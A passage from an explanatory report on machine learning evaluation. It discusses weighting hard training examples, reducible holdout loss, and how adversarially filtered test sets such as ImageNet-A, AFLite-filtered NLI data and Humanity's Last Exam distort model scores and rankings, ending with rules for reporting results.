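| Pasture cow, already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Beach cow that the reference recognises | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| Boat labelled "cow" | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
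| Beach cow that the reference also misses | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 |

The mislabelled boat now gets low priority, whereas focal loss would give it high priority. But the last row shows a serious weakness when a classifier fails because it relies on a shortcut. If the held-out data has the same link between cows and grass, the reference model will learn it too, and the method will treat beach cows as noise. The reference model should therefore learn from data in which the shortcut doesn't work.

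Mindermann and colleagues report faster training and higher accuracy on a wide range of datasets. They aim to lower the overall loss on new data, so those results don't show an improvement for the worst group.

*Beyond Solvability* (2026) applies a related idea to choosing reinforcement learning tasks for language models. It multiplies the room left for improvement by the improvement seen in early training:

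score = (1 − early average reward) · max(0, change in reward)

A task with an early reward of 0.30 that improves by 0.20 scores 0.14. A task scores close to zero if the model has already mastered it, or if the model makes no progress on it, either because the answer key is faulty or because the problem is still too difficult.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

Evidence from adversarial training on perturbed pictures also suggests that fitting the hardest examples can do harm even without a weighting scheme. Networks trained this way often overfit, with accuracy on perturbed test pictures falling late in training while training accuracy keeps rising.

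Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by their average loss over training. They trained networks on the 10,000 easiest pictures, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random, with equal numbers from each class. The main attack repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the error, changing each by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

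Networks trained on the easiest pictures didn't overfit in this way, but those trained on random ones did. Networks trained on the hardest pictures learned almost nothing that carried over to the test set, even with longer training or a different optimiser. When trained on the full dataset, the network fitted the easy pictures first. Its error on attacked test pictures rose later, while its loss on the hardest training pictures was falling fastest.

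The researchers also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change when its input changes. At the same attack strength, the bound was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest pictures as after training on the easiest. At a quarter of that strength, it was about 12 times as high. This pattern fits their theoretical result that hard examples do more damage when the attack is stronger, although a large bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

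This is weaker evidence against giving weight to naturally hard examples. Networks trained on the hardest 10,000 unaltered pictures still reached a reasonable test accuracy, without the severe overfitting. Some of those pictures were also ambiguous or mislabelled, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of bad labels.

Adding progressively harder pictures to the easiest 10,000 still improved the results as long as training stopped early, so removing the hard pictures wasn't the best solution either. With any method that gives hard examples more weight, it is sensible to monitor accuracy on separate data and stop training when it starts to fall.

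### Matching the objective to the cause

The choice of objective depends on the diagnosis and on which labels are available.

| Diagnosed cause of failure | Suitable objective | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many easy examples dominate the loss | Focal loss | Clean labels | Wrong labels gain weight |
| A known cue misleads the model, and the training set has group labels | Group DRO | Enough examples in every group | The network memorises the small groups |
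| A known cue misleads the model, and only a small separate set has group labels | Plain training, then last-layer retraining on balanced groups | A network that has learned the real features | Unstable results if the smallest group is tiny |
| A simple model can predict the label from the cue alone | Product of experts | A biased model that uses little except the cue | The main model learns less from legitimate easy examples |
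| A suspected cue misleads the model, and the training set has no group labels | Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure | Group labels for validation | Results can be worse than plain training if tuned for average accuracy |
| The examples are rare but correctly labelled | Plain loss with balanced groups, and more examples of the rare kind | Varied examples | Heavy weights on a few examples encourage memorisation |
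| The labels are wrong | Plain loss after correction, or reducible holdout loss if there are too many to check | A reference model trained on cleaner data | Sound examples lose priority if the reference also fails on them |
| People disagree about the answer | A loss that compares the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers | Many human labels per example | A few labels give a poor estimate of the spread |
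| Small perturbations change the prediction | Adversarial training with early stopping | A separate set for deciding when to stop | The network overfits the hardest examples |

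## Comparing models on a filtered test set

When the best models all score close to the maximum on an ordinary test, the differences between them are too small to measure. A filtered set spreads the scores out again, which makes the models easier to rank. But the filter selects examples based on particular models' mistakes, so a model's score depends both on how good it is and on how closely its mistakes resemble those models' mistakes.

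### What selection does to a score

Suppose a language model's answers vary from run to run. On a test of 1,000 questions, it answers each of 500 easier questions correctly 95% of the time and each of 500 harder ones correctly 65% of the time, so it averages 80%. In a typical run, it misses 25 of the easier questions and 175 of the harder ones. If a filter keeps those 200 failures, the model's score on them in that run is 0% by construction.

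If the same model then answers the 200 questions again, it should get about 24 of the 25 easier ones right and 114 of the 175 harder ones. Its score is now 69%, although the model hasn't changed. Many of the original failures were bad luck that a second run doesn't repeat. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the expected score on a rerun is

rerun score = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

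with both sums over the whole original test. Filtering on more runs helps only a little. If the filter keeps the questions that the model misses four times out of four, almost none of the easier ones survive, but only seven or eight of the harder ones do, and the model still gets 65% of those right next time.

An image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so the equivalent of a rerun is to train the network again from a new random start. On ImageNet-A, which has a strict filter, this makes little difference, since a newly trained ResNet-50 still gets only 2.2% right. Hendrycks and colleagues used that 2.2% as the baseline when they tested training methods meant to make networks more robust. Training on pictures in altered styles added only 0.13 points, and hiding random parts of the training pictures raised the score to 4.4%. If the baseline had been the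 original network's score of zero, both methods would have seemed to gain about two points more than they did.

For any other model, the score on the adversary's failures is

score = 1 − (errors shared with the adversary) / (errors the adversary made)

The table applies this to the 200 failures and adds two hypothetical rivals.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with the adversary | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the filtered 200 |
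|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, original run | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Adversary, second run | 200 | about 62 | 80% | 69% |
| Close relative of the adversary | 150 | 120 | 85% | 40% |
| Unrelated model | 250 | 80 | 75% | 60% |

The unrelated model makes 100 more errors than the close relative but scores 20 points higher on the filtered set, because 170 of its errors are on questions the filter discarded.

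### AFLite with 18 adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They ran AFLite on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQA. They used 18 pretrained language models as adversaries, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters.

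Le Bras's group filtered each dataset before dividing it into training and test examples, so their models also trained on filtered data. Phang and colleagues filtered only the evaluation examples. They ran AFLite on the training set as usual, but in each round its linear classifiers also made predictions for the evaluation examples, which they had never trained on. The filter removed every evaluation example with a predictability score of at least 0.75, with no limit per round. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation examples. All 18 models were trained separately on the ordinary training data and tested on every version of the evaluation set, so a low score can't result from training on a small or distorted dataset.

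Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all the models. On the full MultiNLI evaluation set, 16 of the 18 models scored above 80%. When the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and Social IQA, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries.

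The weakest models were a mild exception, doing slightly better on three of the four datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak adversaries rely on the same crude rules as weak models, so filtering with a weak adversary keeps the examples that those rules get wrong. A stronger adversary gets these examples right and removes them.

The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary filtered the test set. Strong adversaries greatly distorted the ranking on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own pretrained version. None rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which were already at the bottom, fell several places.

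Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be unstable simply because stronger adversaries leave a larger share of examples that are too hard for any of the models, so scores cluster near chance. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 examples remained, a score of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus three points, so a handful of lucky answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

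Crowding probably explains much of the reshuffling on those two datasets. It explains the changes in order on Cosmos QA and Social IQA less well, because scores there were well above chance. It also doesn't explain why models fell in the ranking when the test set was filtered against them. If filtering only added noise, models near the top would tend to fall and those near the bottom would tend to rise, but no model rose when the test set was filtered against it.

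The experiments can't show which ranking is correct. A model that relies on spurious cues ranks too high on the full test, so a good filter should change the order somewhat. Finding the correct ranking would take a separate measure of ability, such as hand-written examples in which the known cues don't predict the label. An easier check for noise is to split one filtered set into random halves and rank the models on each. If the rankings differ as much between halves as they do between two adversaries, the difference between adversaries may be mostly chance.

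The filters also selected examples on which people disagree. The share of annotators' labels that matched the official label fell from 88.5% on the full MultiNLI set to 73.2% after filtering with the strongest adversary. For SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%, and to 72.1% with a different adversary, ELECTRA-Large. An example needed three matching labels out of five to get an official label, so agreement could not go below 60%, and these drops cover more than half of the possible range. Agreement on the examples removed in the first round stayed at about 90% with every adversary.

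Le Bras's group had found a similar fall on SNLI with three adversaries, and Phang's results suggest that the fall gets larger as adversaries improve. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, the ranking depends heavily on examples where a right-or-wrong score is least reliable. Phang and colleagues suggest comparing models' answers on such examples with the distribution of human answers.

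They found signs of the same unfairness in Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to defeat a model. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, most of the models scored about chance on the second and third rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model the writers had targeted in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. The other models had trained on the same sentence pairs without scoring so low, which suggests that RoBERTa-Large shares mistakes with the adversary because of their common pretraining. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for datasets of this kind.

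In a 2022 version of the work, Phang and colleagues added a third method, TextFooler, which alters existing examples. It could also produce harder tests, and they advise researchers to "tread carefully" when using any of these methods for evaluation.

### The bend at ResNet-50

For images, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks on ordinary test pictures and on pictures from other sources. They wanted to separate a network's robustness from its general accuracy. To do this, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new pictures from ordinary accuracy, using only networks with no special training for robustness. They call the difference from this prediction effective robustness:

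ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones. If a network gets 60% on the new pictures and the curve predicts 58%, its effective robustness is two percentage points. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, a network's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

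ImageNet-A gave a different pattern, with a sharp bend at the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter it. Networks with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above that point, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

Selection could produce both parts of this curve. A weaker network's correct answers are mostly on pictures ResNet-50 also got right, and the filter discarded those. A stronger network gains mainly on pictures ResNet-50 missed, which are the only ones left. In the dragonfly class, for example, the filter kept 11% of the downloaded pictures. If a better network gets one more of every hundred downloads right, and all its gains are among the kept pictures, its accuracy on the kept pictures rises by nine points. This is close to the slope Taori and colleagues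 found, but the match may be partly luck, because their horizontal axis shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rather than on the downloads, and because graduate students later selected from the pictures the filter kept.

ImageNet-A is therefore nearly useless for comparing two weak networks, and it exaggerates the difference between two strong ones. Basart concludes from ImageNet-A and its companion dataset that better architectures can make models much more robust. DeiT-base scored 28% on ImageNet-A, compared with about 2% for a retrained ResNet-50. But at a rate of eight points on ImageNet-A for each point of ordinary accuracy, a gain of about three points in ordinary accuracy would be enough to produce that gap. Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what the higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

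### How filtered sets age

A filtered set is hardest for the models that existed when someone built it. Taori and colleagues point out that BERT reached about human level on SWAG only two months after the dataset appeared. On ImageNet-A, scores rose from about 2% in 2019 to 83.7% by 2021, not far below the graduate students' estimated 90%.

Something similar happened when researchers selected whole tasks instead of single examples. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) recount that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, had to leave out most of the tasks researchers submitted because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. BERT did badly on the eight tasks that remained, but within about two years models had effectively solved them all.

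Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam was new. On 1 April 2025, the top model in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) had 18.6%. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 46.4% on the whole exam, according to Scale AI. The Decoder reported 53% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June.

These scores aren't strictly comparable, since they come from different testers and partly from different sets of questions. The score for Fable 5 may also combine answers from two models, because Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, ran it with a safety arrangement that passes some questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from this exam.

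The rise is too large to be explained by such differences. But it overstates how much models have improved on difficult questions in general, because the exam's selection rule lowered the first scores. Public questions can also leak into training data. Scale Labs describes a private set of questions that the makers hold back to check for this. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned some of the public answers. At the top of the scale, errors in the answer key increasingly limit what can be learned from the scores.

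Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the full Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) among its legacy tests. The company's current index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, which gives less precise scores. For a model that scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about three points in each direction with 1,000 questions, compared with about two points with the original 2,500.

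A test from Google DeepMind shows how hard it can be to separate ageing from the effect of a rerun. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. In May and June 2026, they chose seed questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, and they built the prompts from these. By November, the top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes "significant progress" over six months.

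Some of that high score would appear even if models had not improved. If five models each try a question four times and each gets it right 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 attempts goes wrong, which is enough for the question to pass this part of the filter. Running the original five models again on the finished test would show how much of the later scores comes from better models. Kelly and colleagues also count how often models succeed on every attempt and on close variants of the same question, to avoid relying on single attempts. By this stricter measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%.

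### The case against adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark can be good without examples that current models get wrong, and that collecting such examples isn't enough to make it good. They note that anyone could build a test entirely from a model's errors, however good the model is.

They worry mainly that filtered leaderboards may encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better", because a model can reach the top either by making fewer errors than the adversary or merely by making different ones. Researchers could, for example, pretrain a model on text that the adversary never saw, so that the two models' mistakes are less likely to coincide. The unrelated model in the table above would rank first on such a leaderboard, despite having the lowest overall accuracy of the three.

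Another objection is that filtering removes whole skills from the test. If the adversary handles negation well, few examples with negation survive, and a later model that handles it badly loses few points. Using more adversaries doesn't solve this, because the test still loses the skills they all share.

Bowman and Dahl would rather build ordinary tests that are well designed, carefully labelled and large enough, but they acknowledge that this is expensive. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy takes a few thousand examples. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 sentence pairs with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions. Filtering is attractive largely because it avoids this expense.

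Basart values ImageNet-A because its filter removes pictures that models can classify from simple cues, so researchers can see how models do without those cues. This was not a reply to Bowman and Dahl. A larger ordinary test wouldn't show the same thing if the new examples contained the same cues. A model that associates "nobody" with contradiction would do as well on a million SNLI examples as on ten thousand. Bowman and Dahl would answer that the cues should not be in the test to begin with, and they propose paying writers extra to avoid overused words and having experts fill gaps in the test. They admit that it will be hard to prove these measures work.

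Phang's experiments are the most direct test of the dispute. They support the worry about incentives, since a model's rank depended on its relationship to the adversary. Bowman also co-authored this work, so the support isn't independent. Its conclusion is milder than the earlier paper's: Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial datasets a viable way to build harder tests if researchers take care.

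The objections are strongest against a public leaderboard based on one adversary. They matter much less when a team uses a filtered set to look for its own model's failures, because the team gains nothing if its model merely differs from the adversary. For comparing models, Bowman and Dahl suggest adversarial competitions, which measure how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat each system. Each model faces a search aimed at its own weaknesses, so no model benefits from being unlike a shared adversary. Redwood Research made this kind of measurement when it timed searches for its injury classifier's failures. But people have to repeat the search for every new model, with similar skill and effort each time.

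### Rules for reporting

Anyone who does compare models on a filtered set can avoid the worst distortions by following these rules:

1. Select the examples with several adversary models from unrelated families, and leave those models and their close relatives out of the ranking.
2. If an adversary's score has to appear, run or train the model again and report the new score.
3. Report each model's score on the unfiltered pool beside its score on the filtered set.
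4. Give a confidence interval for the difference between two models as well as for each score.
5. State the exact version of every adversary, the date of the selection, the number of attempts and the rule for keeping an example.

The first rule is hard to follow when comparing language models, because a few companies make most of the leading ones. Kelly's five adversaries came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and so did all 12 models in the paper's main comparison. A partial solution is to compare each pair of models only on examples that neither company's models helped to select. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining diverse adversaries, but they warn that this takes much more computing time and wouldn't reduce the number of examples people disagree on, since every adversary they tried selected such examples.

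The unfiltered score is the main way to detect lost skills. If one model leads another by ten points on the filtered set but trails it by three on the full pool, it probably avoids the adversary's mistakes but makes different ones.

Confidence intervals often show that a ranking is less exact than it looks. Scale AI's table from April 2025 lists seven models as joint fourth, with scores from 6.58% to 8.61%, because the margins of error are about one point either way. When two models answer the same questions, comparing their separate intervals can also hide a real difference. The uncertainty in the difference depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose two models score 44% and 40% on 500 examples. If only one of them is right on 60 examples, split 40 to 20, the 95% interval for the difference is from one to seven points, so the lead is probably real. If only one is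 right on 240 examples, split 130 to 110, the interval is from minus two to ten points, so the lead could be due to chance.

The version and date matter because the same product name can cover several models within a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, five months after the original Fable 5. A test described as "hard for Claude Fable" could have used any of the three. Kelly and colleagues give the names and version numbers of all five adversaries, the number of attempts and the months when the selection took place, so anyone who still has access to those models can repeat it.
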